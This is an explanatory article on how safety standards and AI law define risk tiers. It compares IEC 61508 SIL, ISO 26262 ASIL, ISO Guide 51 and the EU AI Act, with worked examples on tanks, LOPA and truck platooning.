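# How safety standards and AI law define risk tiers, and where the definitions disagree

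## What a risk tier is and what it decides

A risk tier is a category that determines which safety duties apply to anything in it. For example, the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, bans workplace use of software that infers workers' emotions from a camera, except for medical purposes. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) interprets the excepted uses as high-risk. IEC 61508, the general engineering standard for electronic safeguards, assigns the same software a level only if it does something to prevent injury, such as stopping a machine.

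Tiers exist because proving safety is expensive. *Normes pour la Sûreté de fonctionnement* (Quéré and Baufreton, 2017), a comparison of safety standards across aviation, cars, rail, nuclear power and space, points out that engineers know how to build very trustworthy systems, but cost and technical feasibility limit how often they can do it. All of these industries therefore decide how much trust each system needs and require evidence to match. Lawmakers set legal duties in much the same way. With tiers, nobody has to argue from scratch what proof each new product needs, but the boundaries matter a great deal because two nearly identical products on either side of one can face very different amounts of work.

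### Harm, hazard and risk

The shared vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014), which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish for people who draft standards. It defines harm as "injury or damage to the health of people ...". A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a spinning blade that could sever a finger. Risk is the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm".

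The AI Act's definition of risk, point 2 in the European Commission's *Article 3*, differs from this only by an added "an". The EU's general product safety law has nearly the same definition, which the European Union Agency for Railways' *Risk* reproduces. ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, also has nearly the same definition, according to the Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers. The written definitions therefore agree about what risk is, but difficulties arise when someone has to put values on its two parts.

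Severity is how bad the harm would be. Money is a workable unit for harm to property, but not for harm to a right such as free expression. In its impact assessment for the AI Act, the Commission concluded that effects on fundamental rights could not be quantified, at least in money. Courts still sometimes put a monetary value on such harms. Gasiola and colleagues cite a case in which the EU's court awarded €400 to a person whose data the Commission had unlawfully transferred. They suggest ranking harms by how far they interfere with rights, without attaching an amount to each.

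Guide 51 splits the probability of harm into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. For the blade, these are how often someone reaches in, whether the blade is turning when they do, and whether they can pull back in time.

The figure also depends on which event one counts. Gasiola and colleagues contrast the chance that a given interaction with an AI system causes harm with the chance that at least one interaction does so during a year. Suppose each use has a one-in-ten-million (10⁻⁷) chance of causing harm and a service handles 100 million uses a year. If the uses are independent, the chance of at least one harm in the year is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^(10⁸), which is above 99.99%. Both probabilities are correct, and the definition of risk does not specify which one to use. Assigning a probability is even harder for events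 that have never happened, because someone who relies strictly on observed frequencies may enter zero, while someone who starts from a prior estimate will enter something higher.

Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. No product is free of all risk, and the guide discourages the word "safe" as a label because buyers may take it as a guarantee. It recommends "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", for example. Every set of tiers depends on a judgement about what risk is tolerable, whether or not its drafters wrote that judgement down.

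### Three different things called a risk level

A guide by the IEC (2004) illustrates the difference between them with a machine that has a rotating blade under a hinged cover. A worker lifts the cover for cleaning, and an interlock cuts power to the motor and applies a brake whenever the cover opens.

A hazard rating grades the danger from a machine's blade. It depends on how severe the injury could be, from a bruise to an amputation, and how often a worker lifts the blade's cover, from less than once a month to many times a day.

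An integrity level grades the interlock by how likely it is to work when someone needs it. In the IEC's example, the blade must stop within one second once the cover has risen 5 mm, and this safety function (something a system does to prevent or limit harm) must meet safety integrity level (SIL) 2. There are four levels, and SIL 4 is the strictest. Worse injuries and more frequent exposure call for a higher SIL, so the hazard rating and the integrity level tend to rise together, although one describes the hazard and the other describes the interlock. Some protection has no integrity level. Insulation that withstands a motor's heat guards against the same hazard as a sensor that switches the motor off when it overheats. The sensor performs a safety function, but the insulation does not respond to any input, so functional safety, the subject of IEC 61508, does not cover it.

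A legal class determines which procedure applies. The blade machine's class might depend only on whether that type of machine appears on a list, and the class would decide whether the maker can sign its own declaration or needs an outside check. "High-risk" in the AI Act is a class of this kind. A system stays high-risk even after its maker has reduced the risk to an acceptable level, because the label determines which duties apply and does not measure the remaining risk.

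The car industry's automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) is partly a hazard rating and partly an integrity level. Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024) argue in *Risk Management Core* that IEC 61508 separates how much a safeguard reduces risk from how dependably it performs, whereas ISO 26262, the car standard, merges the two when engineers determine an ASIL. They also find that ISO 26262 doesn't state how much risk is acceptable or how much risk reduction each level must deliver. Quéré and Baufreton's slides describe the ASIL both as a characteristic of a hazard and as the development effort that the hazard requires. "ASIL D", the strictest of the four levels, can therefore refer to either a very dangerous failure or a very carefully built part.

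### Who issues the schemes, and whether they bind

IEC 61508 grades electronic safety functions from SIL 1 to SIL 4. The draft third edition, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC, 2025), describes IEC publications as recommendations, so the standard is binding only where a contract, a regulator or a law requires it.

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles, with levels from ASIL A to ASIL D. It is also voluntary, but carmakers commonly require it in their contracts with suppliers.

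Medical device classes come from legislation. The EU has classes I, IIa, IIb and III. The United States has classes I, II and III, which the Food and Drug Administration applies. A maker cannot lawfully sell a device without meeting the requirements for its class.

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. The Act is directly binding in every member state, bans some AI practices and places strict requirements on high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and postponed the high-risk requirements, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) summarises.

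Thresholds for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and go into many different products, come from the AI Act and from developers. The AI Act attaches binding duties to models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. Developers set their own capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. These thresholds bind a company only through its own commitment, except where a law incorporates them.

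### Standards, harmonised standards and notified bodies

A standard is a document in which experts, working through a recognised body, agree on requirements or methods. Guide 51 sorts safety standards by breadth. A basic safety standard sets out principles for a wide range of products, a group standard covers a family of products that concerns several committees, and a product standard covers one product or family within a single committee's field. The first four parts of IEC 61508 are basic safety standards, and committees writing narrower standards are supposed to build on them where they can. Independent certification firms, not the IEC, certify compliance.

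A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission has requested in support of an EU law. Once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product that follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). A firm may choose not to follow the standard, but it must then show in another way that its product meets those requirements.

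IEC 61508 shows the difference. Omron's *Is Application Of IEC 61508 Compulsory Under Any EC Directive?* reproduces answers the IEC gave in 2005, when the European edition, EN 61508, was not harmonised. A firm relying on it therefore had to explain in its technical file how it satisfied each legal requirement. The catalogue entry for EVS's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), the Estonian edition of part 4, still lists "None" under directives and regulations. A related machinery standard, EN 62061, did gain harmonised status, because its drafters restricted it to requirements on the product. CENELEC, the European electrotechnical standards body, prepared the later edition under a Commission mandate. IEC 61508 covers a safeguard from first concept to disposal, including operation and maintenance by its owner, so it fits awkwardly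 with laws about what a maker may sell.

A notified body is an outside organisation that a national authority has approved to check products against EU law and has reported, or "notified", to the Commission. It tests, inspects and issues certificates, and the manufacturer normally pays. This outside check is called third-party conformity assessment, and the alternative is for the manufacturer to assess its own product.

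A high legal risk class does not always require assessment by a notified body. Under the amended AI Act, having a high-risk AI system as a safety component does not by itself oblige the manufacturer of a regulated product to choose an outside check if the law for that product does not require one. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they apply harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, they must now also apply harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, so they cannot use this option until such standards or specifications exist. The standards are late, which the European Union cites as one reason compliance has been more burdensome than expected.

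### The five choices behind any set of tiers

Anyone who draws up risk tiers has to settle what to classify, which harms to count, how to combine probability with severity, who decides, and what consequences each tier has. Two schemes can both use Guide 51's exact definition of risk and still differ on all five.

A risk tier can apply to something smaller than a whole system. Quéré and Baufreton found that the car industry first assigns a level to a safety goal, a top-level requirement such as keeping the headlights on, while aviation and rail first assign one to a function. The car standard also allows parts with different levels inside one electronic control unit, whereas the other industries they compared grade the unit's software as a whole. Under IEC 61508, if one system performs several safety functions that are not sufficiently independent, the requirements for the highest SIL among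 them apply to the whole system. The AI Act mostly classifies an AI system together with its intended purpose, which is the use its provider gives in the instructions, marketing and technical documents. For systemic risk, it classifies the model, which has no single purpose.

The schemes differ on which harms count more than their common definition suggests. Guide 51 includes damage to property and the environment. ISO 26262 concentrates on physical injury, and only when malfunctioning electronics cause it. The AI Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights, and also names democracy, the rule of law and the environment. For example, a car's emotion-reading camera that works as designed poses no hazard under ISO 26262, even if it invades a delivery driver's privacy at work.

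Combining the two parts of risk looks like arithmetic, and the simplest method is. Expected risk multiplies the probability of each possible harm by its severity and adds up the results:

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Here E ranges over the possible harmful events, P(E) is the probability of each and s(E) is its severity. Suppose a plant has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing 1,000 people, and a machine has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing one. Both have 0.001 expected deaths a year, so a scheme based on expected risk puts them in the same tier. A severity-first scheme sets a threshold on severity and considers probability only for events that pass it. If the threshold were 100 deaths, the plant would get full scrutiny and the machine would be excluded before anyone estimated its probability of killing someone. A probability-first scheme could exclude the plant and scrutinize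 the machine. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act is implicitly severity-first, since it bans some uses regardless of how probable the harm is, and that it also balances harm against the system's purpose and the cost of regulating it. That would explain why the same emotion-recognition technique can be banned in one use but not in another.

Who decides the tier depends partly on whether risk is assessed when the rules are written or later, for a particular product. Guide 51 lets a standards committee either assess known hazards itself and write the result into the standard, or leave the assessment to the manufacturer. IEC 61508 takes the second approach. It does not set a SIL for any particular function or prescribe a method for choosing one. EU legislators did much of the sorting in advance by listing uses in the AI Act, but the provider still defines the system's intended purpose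 and can argue that a listed system poses no significant risk in practice.

A risk tier may require engineering work or an outside check, or it may ban a system. At ASIL A, engineers can state system requirements in ordinary language and test against them, while at ASIL D they add semi-formal notation and tests that draw on interface analysis and field experience. The AI Act bans systems in its highest tier from the market and imposes requirements on those in the next tier down, including risk management. At the bottom of a scale, there may be no obligations. IEC 61508, for example, does not apply where a single system can provide all the safety functions and the integrity they need is below SIL 1.

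## Safety integrity levels in IEC 61508

A safety integrity level (SIL) limits how often one safety function may fail dangerously. For a tank that fills with petrol from a pipeline, for example, the safety function could be to stop the flow before the tank overflows. A sensor near the top detects a high level, a controller reads the sensor, and a valve shuts the inlet. The SIL applies to the sensor, controller and valve together.

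A safety integrity level (SIL) is a property of a safety function, not of a system or any part of one, according to the IEC explanation reproduced in Omron's *What Is A Safety Integrity Level (SIL)?*. This means that neither a valve nor its manufacturer can have a SIL, although suppliers still advertise "SIL 2 valves". Omron's *What Is Meant By A SILn System, Subsystem Or Component?* gives the phrase a legitimate meaning, which is that a function using the valve can claim SIL 2 at most. Whether the function achieves SIL 2 also depends on its other components. Suppose a sensor, a controller and a valve each have a 0.5% chance of failing when a tank is about to overflow. Each figure is within the SIL 2 range, but the function fails if any one of the three does, so its chance of failure is about 1.5%, which is only SIL 1. Bad installation can also stop a function from achieving its SIL even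 when its parts are good, according to another IEC answer in Omron's *Suppliers are quoting that their products conform to IEC 61508*.

The level depends on the tank's owner too. A stuck valve shows no sign of trouble until someone tries to close it, so regular testing matters a great deal. Foord, Gulland and colleagues (2004), in *Applying the Latest Standard for Functional Safety*, give a simple approximation:

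Probability of failure on demand = T / (2 × MTTF)

T is the time between tests and MTTF is the mean time to failure. Suppose a valve fails once in 50 years on average. If the owner tests it every two years, the probability is 2%, which is in the SIL 1 range. Testing it every three months lowers the probability to 0.25%, in the SIL 2 range.

### Low and high demand

IEC 61508 has two numerical scales, one for safety functions that are rarely needed and one for those needed often or all the time. Foord and colleagues use a car to explain the difference. An airbag may never have to inflate, so it is measured by the probability that it fails in a crash. Steering is in constant use and its failure can cause an accident at once, so it is measured by how many times it fails per hour. The standard calls the first case low demand and the second high or continuous demand, with the boundary at roughly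 one demand a year.

| SIL | Low demand: average probability of dangerous failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | High or continuous demand: dangerous failures per hour | Approximate mean time to failure, in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,000 to 10,000 |
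| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The two failure columns come from the standard, and Foord and colleagues add the other two as working aids. The risk reduction factor is one divided by the probability of failure, so a SIL 2 function makes an accident between 100 and 1,000 times rarer. The two failure scales differ by a factor of about 10,000 because a year has 8,760 hours, and they roughly agree for a function that faces one demand a year.

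One piece of equipment can have two levels at once. Foord and colleagues describe a function with a mean time to failure of 50 years that guards against two hazards. The first hazard arises 25 times a year, so the hourly scale applies and the function achieves SIL 1. The second arises once in ten years. Because the first hazard's frequent demands in effect test the equipment every two weeks (0.04 years), its probability of failure on demand is 0.04 / (2 × 50), or 4 × 10⁻⁴, and the function achieves SIL 3 for the second hazard.

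High levels are rare in practice. On an offshore gas platform that Foord and colleagues consider reasonably typical, assessors reviewed 300 functions and assigned no level to 281, SIL 1 to 18 and SIL 2 to one. In the process industries, which include refineries and chemical plants, SIL 4 requirements are so unusual that Foord and colleagues treat them, and even SIL 3 requirements, as a sign that the plant itself needs redesigning. IEC does not allow a failure target below 10⁻⁵ per demand or 10⁻⁹ per hour for a single system, because it considers that relatively complex systems cannot currently do better.

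### The tolerable rate

To find the safety integrity level a function needs, an engineer estimates how often the accident would happen without the function, decides what frequency is tolerable, and accounts for how much any other protection reduces the frequency. The function must provide the remaining reduction.

Suppose the petrol tank would overflow 0.05 times a year, or once in 20 years, with nothing to stop it, and the operator will tolerate one overflow in 100,000 years. Then:

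Allowed probability of failure = tolerable rate / unprotected rate = 10⁻⁵ / 0.05 = 2 × 10⁻⁴

That is SIL 3. If the operator instead tolerates one overflow in 10,000 years, the allowed probability is 2 × 10⁻³, and the same function on the same tank needs only SIL 2.

IEC 61508 does not specify the right rate, which according to IEC depends on the country's law and on criteria set by the organisation using the equipment. Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, objects that the standard defines tolerable risk as risk that is acceptable by society's current values, without specifying who accepts it. More than 5,000 people a year were dying on German roads at the time, and Germans continued to drive. Ladkin points out that, on one reading of the definition, this meant the roads were safe and police campaigns to reduce the deaths were working against society's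 values.

IEC 61508 lists sources to consult, including regulators' guidance, industry standards, expert advice and the views of the people exposed to the risk. These narrow the choice of target but can still leave a lot of room. British practice has a band between intolerable and broadly acceptable risk, within which a company must reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Foord and colleagues report a study of a gas compressor in which this band ran from a one-in-a-thousand to a one-in-a-million chance of death per person per year. Each SIL covers a factor of ten, so moving the target from one end of that thousandfold range to the other would change the required SIL by three levels.

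The target also has to cover everything else that could kill the same worker, so the required SIL can't be worked out from one hazard alone. *Common Misunderstandings About the Practical Application of IEC 61508* (Pearce, Catmur and Stevens, 2004) gives the example of identical sensors guarding identical furnaces on two plants. If a furnace rupture is one of three potentially fatal hazards on the first plant, the sensors might need SIL 1. If it is one of 100 on the second, they might need SIL 3, because each hazard can account for only a small share of the target.

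### The risk graph

A plant may have hundreds of functions to assess and poor records of past incidents. A risk graph replaces the division with four multiple-choice questions. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Extension to Chapter 2. SIL Allocation and Allocation Methods*, trace it to a German standard and note that engineers first used it for machinery. The team imagines that the safety function does not exist and then answers these questions:

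1. How bad would the accident be? In the process industry's example, the answers are a minor injury, 0.01 to 0.1 expected deaths, 0.1 to 1, and more than 1.
2. Are people in the danger zone less than 10% of the time, or more?
3. Could they avoid the harm? Torres-Echeverria, in *On the Use of LOPA and Risk Graphs for SIL determination*, lists strict conditions for a yes. Something must alert the operator that the safety system has failed, there must be a separate way to shut down or escape, and there must be enough time, such as an hour.
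4. How often would the dangerous situation arise? The bands in the example are below 0.1 times a year, 0.1 to 1, and 1 to 10.

The first three answers determine the row of the graph, and the fourth, the frequency, determines the column. If the first three answers are all the worst possible, the graph gives SIL 3 for the lowest frequency band, SIL 4 for the middle one, and "b" for the highest, meaning that a single safety function is not enough. Suppose an explosion at the petrol tank could kill a dozen people, operators are usually nearby, and they would have no time to get away. The tank's frequency of 0.05 times a year is in the lowest band, so the graph gives SIL 3.

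The team reached that answer without naming a tolerable rate, because whoever drew the graph had already built one in. Calibration means choosing that rate deliberately. The designer puts a number on every answer so that the levels in the graph match the company's own risk criteria. In Lundteigen and Rausand's procedure, the designer calculates this for each cell:

Required probability of failure = tolerable frequency / (F × P × W)

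F is the probability that someone is present, P the probability that they cannot avoid the harm, and W the highest frequency in the band. In the worked example, the company tolerates an accident with more than ten deaths once in a million years, F and P are both 1, and W is 0.1 a year. The result is 10⁻⁵, which counts there as beyond SIL 4, so the cell is marked "b". The petrol tank would fall in that cell, so the same four facts about it would now lead to a requirement for more than one safety function instead of SIL 3. The graph overshoots slightly because it has to assume the top of the band. Dividing 10⁻⁶ by the tank's actual 0.05 gives 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is SIL 4.

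IEC describes the methods in its standard as simplified illustrations of principles, and Torres-Echeverria warns against using its example risk graphs without calibrating them. Pearce and colleagues, writing as consultants, nevertheless noticed firms copying the examples into their written procedures, apparently without considering what risk they would tolerate. They do not say how many firms did this. They also found that two teams using a risk graph on the same system do not always arrive at the same level, and they cite other researchers who think a different result is very likely.

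### Layer of protection analysis

Layer of protection analysis, or LOPA, uses explicit frequencies. The team takes a hazard from an earlier study and looks up the tolerable frequency for an accident that severe. It then lists each event that could start the accident, along with its frequency.

Next, the team multiplies the frequency of each cause by the probability that each existing layer of protection fails. A layer might be a relief valve, or an alarm and an operator who responds to it. If the tolerable frequency is for deaths, the team also multiplies by "conditional modifiers", such as the probability that leaking vapour ignites or that someone is standing nearby. The team then adds up the results for all the causes to get the total frequency without the new safety function. The tolerable frequency divided by this total is the highest probability of failure that the new safety function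 may have.

Lundteigen and Rausand work through an example in which a rotor spins too fast and breaks its casing. With existing protection, three causes together would still lead to 0.0021 accidents a year. The tolerable frequency is 10⁻⁵ a year, so the new safety function can fail at most about 0.5% of the time, which corresponds to SIL 2.

For the petrol tank, crediting an independent alarm that fails one time in ten cuts the rate from 0.05 to 0.005 a year. The allowed probability of failure rises to 2 × 10⁻³, so the function needs SIL 2 instead of SIL 3. The target of 10⁻⁵ might also be for fatal accidents rather than overflows. In that case, if the vapour ignites half the time and someone is close enough to die one time in five, the rate drops by another factor of ten and the function needs only SIL 1. Each of these numbers looks reasonable, but the resulting SIL depends heavily on whether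 they are accurate and independent of each other.

*Where are your SIL assessments now?* draws on Fearnley's years of leading these assessments to describe how their assumptions can be wrong. An alarm deserves credit for reducing risk only if the operator has time to act, and British guidance asks for at least 20 minutes. One team wanted credit for operators pressing a compressor's emergency stop when an alarm sounded. Fearnley had the team ring the control room, and staff there said they would send someone to look at the machine and wait for the automatic trip, because a restart takes 24 hours. Sending someone to look also puts a person next to the hazard, so a team that credits the alarm often cannot also assume that the area is probably empty. On other sites, teams assumed that people were unlikely to be present because the area was restricted, but the restricted zone was a line painted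 on the ground or a storage area for spare equipment.

This is one consultant's experience, with no figures for how common the problems are. Fearnley doesn't accuse anyone of bad faith, and has found that a risk graph and a LOPA give essentially the same level if the company calibrates them consistently. Torres-Echeverria considers LOPA more rigorous, mainly because it leaves a record that someone else can check. But neither method properly accounts for a single fault that disables several layers of protection.

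### Fifteen studies of the same problem

In 2005 a petrol tank at the Buncefield depot in England overflowed and the vapour exploded. The official investigators recommended that the industry assess integrity levels by commonly agreed methods, and fuel companies sent layers of protection analysis (LOPA) studies of their tanks to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British regulator. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009, HSE report RR716) uses data from 15 of the studies and reviews seven in detail.

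| Quantity | Lowest study | Highest study | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events that could start an overfill, per year | 0.000235 | 11.8 | about 50,000 |
| Conditional modifiers, multiplied together | 0.00039 | 0.0675 | about 170 |
| Failure probability of existing layers, multiplied together | 0.001 | 0.19 | 190 |
| Accidents per year before crediting those layers | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.038 | about 180,000 |

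The second row leaves out a study for which the report lists the "probability" of a fatality as 10.

The final levels differed much less. Eleven of the 15 studies ended at SIL 2, one at SIL 1, and three recommended no level. But these levels often do not match the studies' own numbers. Chambers and colleagues list the probability of failure that each study's figures would allow. For the 11 studies that ended at SIL 2, only two of these probabilities are in the SIL 2 range. Four are in the SIL 1 range, four correspond to less than SIL 1, and one corresponds to SIL 3. Perhaps the consultants who did most of the studies already thought SIL 2 was right for a fuel tank, or perhaps they wanted a margin for poor data. The reviewers called recommending better protection a good position to take, given the problems they had found.

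Some of the spread in the inputs must reflect real differences between the sites, which stored petrol, kerosene or ethanol and received it by ship, pipeline or rail. Different risk targets explain little of the spread, because 13 of the 15 studies used the same criterion, one in a million a year, although many studies did not make clear what their target covered.

Chambers and colleagues put much of the blame on the data and how the analysts used them. Many studies took generic figures from IEC 61511, the version of IEC 61508 for the process industries, without showing that they suited the site. This mattered most for human error, which dominated many of the estimates. Several studies split a cause into steps and multiplied the probabilities as if the steps were independent, which can produce a very low frequency. Others counted the same fact more than once, for instance by using low staffing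 to reduce both the probability that anyone was nearby and the probability of a death. In many studies the protection layers were not clearly independent, and often seemed to share a level sensor or a controller.

One company multiplied its estimated accident rate by 0.2 because its staff were trained and by 0.5 because it had a fire alarm and emergency procedures. Together, these factors cut the estimate tenfold, which is the range one SIL covers. The reviewers recommended removing both factors.

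Only one of the 15 studies tested how much its conclusion depended on its assumptions, and it varied just one assumption. Chambers and colleagues worked only from the documents and accepted the companies' descriptions of their sites without checking them, so they could not tell which figures were most accurate.

### Random and systematic failure

These calculations treat failure as random, which suits hardware that wears out. Engineers can't predict when a particular relay will burn out or a particular valve will corrode, but records from many relays and valves give a usable average failure rate. IEC considers such estimates reasonably accurate and lets engineers use the rules of probability to divide a target among the parts.

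A systematic failure comes from a mistake, such as an engineer entering the wrong height for the tank or a programmer mishandling an unusual sensor reading. The fault is present from the first day and causes a failure whenever the conditions that trigger it arise. Duplicating the equipment works well against random failure but may not help against systematic failure. Two independent controllers that each fail one time in 100 will both fail one time in 10,000, but if they run the same faulty program, the same conditions will make both fail together.

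The specification can also be wrong. Fowler (2022), in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, argues that safety engineers in rail and air traffic management have concentrated on whether safety functions are reliable and neglected how much risk those functions would remove if they never failed. A valve that always closes but takes ten minutes to do so is reliable, but it cannot prevent a tank from overflowing in five. Fowler adds that a function can create new risk by acting at the wrong time.

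Abbott Risk Consulting's *Application Notes 9* (2022) divides safety integrity into a hardware part, which is quantified, and a systematic part, which is not. For the systematic part, IEC 61508 prescribes methods of specification, design and testing that become more demanding as the SIL rises. Software has no SIL on its own, according to the IEC answer in Omron's *What Does Software Safety Integrity Mean*, so "SIL 3 software" is shorthand for software developed with techniques suited to a particular SIL 3 safety function.

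Critics object that a label such as SIL 3 then means an estimated probability of failure for hardware but a list of methods followed for software. Two teams could follow the same list and leave very different numbers of faults, and the label would not show the difference. An engineer might calculate a failure probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for the tank's sensor, controller and valve while the program contains an error that makes failure certain on one type of delivery.

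In the draft third edition of IEC 61508, the IEC accepts that the probability of systematic failure cannot in general be quantified. A developer may still claim that a function achieves its target if they have met all the standard's requirements, which are based on industrial experience and judgement. The draft also adds IEC definitions for artificial intelligence.

The best argument for this arrangement is that measurement is often impractical. To show with 95% confidence that a probability of failure is below p, a tester needs about 3/p realistic trials in a row without a failure. The weakest SIL 1 target, 0.1, takes 30 trials. The petrol tank's target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ would take 15,000 simulated overfills, which might be feasible for a simple program if the simulations were realistic enough. A continuously operating function would need about 3 × 10⁸ hours (34,000 years on a single unit) without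 failure just to qualify for SIL 4. The standard also accepts evidence from past use in place of the prescribed design methods, but few products have a record that long, and a new version of the software may not behave like the old one.

The reply justifies requiring careful methods where nobody can measure the result, but following those methods does not measure how often the software fails. The IEC offers no failure data showing that software written to SIL 3 fails a tenth as often as software written to SIL 2.

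## Automotive safety integrity levels in ISO 26262

Engineers assign an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) by rating a hazardous event, which is a malfunction combined with a driving situation. They rate how badly the event could injure people, how often a car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous, and how likely the people involved are to avoid the harm. A car braking hard by itself on a busy motorway is one hazardous event, and the same fault in an empty car park is another.

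Under IEC 61508, the petrol tank's safety integrity level changed when the operator chose a different tolerable accident rate. Under ISO 26262, a car engineer uses the three ratings to look up the level in a fixed table, and doesn't choose a tolerable accident rate.

### Severity, exposure and controllability

The classes below are as they appear in *Final version Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment and Functional Safety Concept* (2022), the safety analysis from ENSEMBLE, a European project on trucks that drive close together in platoons.

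| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Less than once a year for most drivers | At least 99% of drivers can avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | A few times a year, or under 1% of operating time | At least 90% can avoid harm |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain, or death | Once a month or more, or 1% to 10% of operating time | Under 90% can avoid harm |
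| 4 | (no such class) | Almost every drive, or over 10% of operating time | (no such class) |

The severity classes use a medical scale that grades injuries from 1 (minor) to 6 (unsurvivable). An event is S3 if it has more than a 10% chance of causing a grade 5 or 6 injury. Otherwise, it is S2 if it has more than a 10% chance of causing an injury of grade 3 or worse. A crash with an 8% chance of killing someone can therefore be S2.

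Exposure describes the driving situation and not the fault. Driving on a motorway with another vehicle behind is E4, however rarely the brakes misbehave.

A zero in any of the three ratings means the event gets no ASIL. For everything else, engineers use this table:

| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
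| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

QM stands for quality management, the ordinary process a carmaker uses for any part. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives a shortcut that replaces the table with the sum of the three class numbers. A total of 10 is ASIL D, 9 is C, 8 is B, 7 is A, and anything lower is QM. Half of the 36 combinations are QM and only one is ASIL D.

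Adding the class numbers works because the classes are roughly logarithmic. The share of drivers who fail to avoid the harm is up to 1% in C1, up to 10% in C2 and more than 10% in C3. Exposure measured by operating time also rises about tenfold with each class from E2 to E4. A difference of one ASIL therefore corresponds very roughly to a factor of ten in the probability of harm. Severity fits less well, since the classes don't equate one death with ten severe injuries.

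*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) gives ASIL D as the typical rating for an airbag that inflates for no reason, ASIL B for failed brake lights, and ASIL A for the loss of the rear lights on both sides.

### Unintended braking on a motorway

In one of ENSEMBLE's hazardous events, the last truck in a platoon is travelling at 90 km/h when a malfunction makes it brake at 3.5 m/s², with another vehicle at least one second behind. If the driver of that vehicle does nothing, it hits the truck at about 46 km/h. ENSEMBLE rated the severity S3. It rated the exposure E4 because people normally drive at that distance. After reacting, the driver behind would have about 2.15 seconds to brake and would need to slow at about 4.2 m/s². The project judged that at least 99% of drivers could manage this, which is C1. The three ratings add up to 8, so the event is ASIL B.

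The project's controllability scale depends on how hard the driver has to brake:

- Up to 3 m/s² is C0, so there would be no ASIL.
- From there up to 5 m/s² is C1, which gives ASIL B.
- From there up to 8 m/s² is C2, which gives ASIL C.
- Above 8 m/s² is C3, which gives ASIL D.

A malfunction that made the truck brake much harder could therefore move the event from B to D with no change in severity or exposure.

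Exposure moves the level in the same way. ENSEMBLE also rated the case where the vehicle behind is less than one second away. The driver of that vehicle has less time (1.75 seconds) and must brake harder (4.5 m/s²), but the rating is still C1. The project considered such close following less common and rated it E3, so the total fell to 7 and the event is only ASIL A. If it were rare enough for E2, the event would need only ordinary quality management. The more dangerous gap gets the lower level because it is rarer. The difference has no practical effect here because one safety goal covers both events and takes the higher level, B.

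The ASIL B rating also depends on what the engineers counted as part of the system. ENSEMBLE assumed that the truck's braking system would reject any request from the platooning function to brake harder than 3.5 m/s², and that this safeguard would meet ASIL D. The platooning function could then have a lower level because the strictest requirement applied to the braking system instead.

Removing the driver has a larger effect. ENSEMBLE also analysed a version of the platoon in which no one is responsible for driving the following trucks. The version with drivers had one safety goal, at ASIL B, while the driverless version had 16, ten of them at ASIL D. The increase is partly because the driverless system does more, including steering, and partly because the engineers could no longer count on a driver to correct a fault. Lohn expects the same upward shift for automated cars generally. A developer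 can counter it by limiting where the vehicle operates, for instance to dry and sunny places, which lowers exposure to dangerous conditions.

### The missing input, and the hardware targets

The probability that the part fails is not one of the three ratings. ENSEMBLE writes the frequency of a hazardous event as:

f = E × λ

E is the probability of being in the situation and λ is the system's failure rate. Engineers leave λ out when they determine the ASIL, because the ASIL's requirements are supposed to make λ low enough. *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development according to ISO* (2020) explains that they also ignore any safety mechanisms inside the system. Two brake controllers that do the same job in the same vehicle therefore get the same ASIL, even if one has an excellent record and the other is badly built. This stops a company from using an optimistic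 estimate of its own reliability to avoid the work that would test that estimate.

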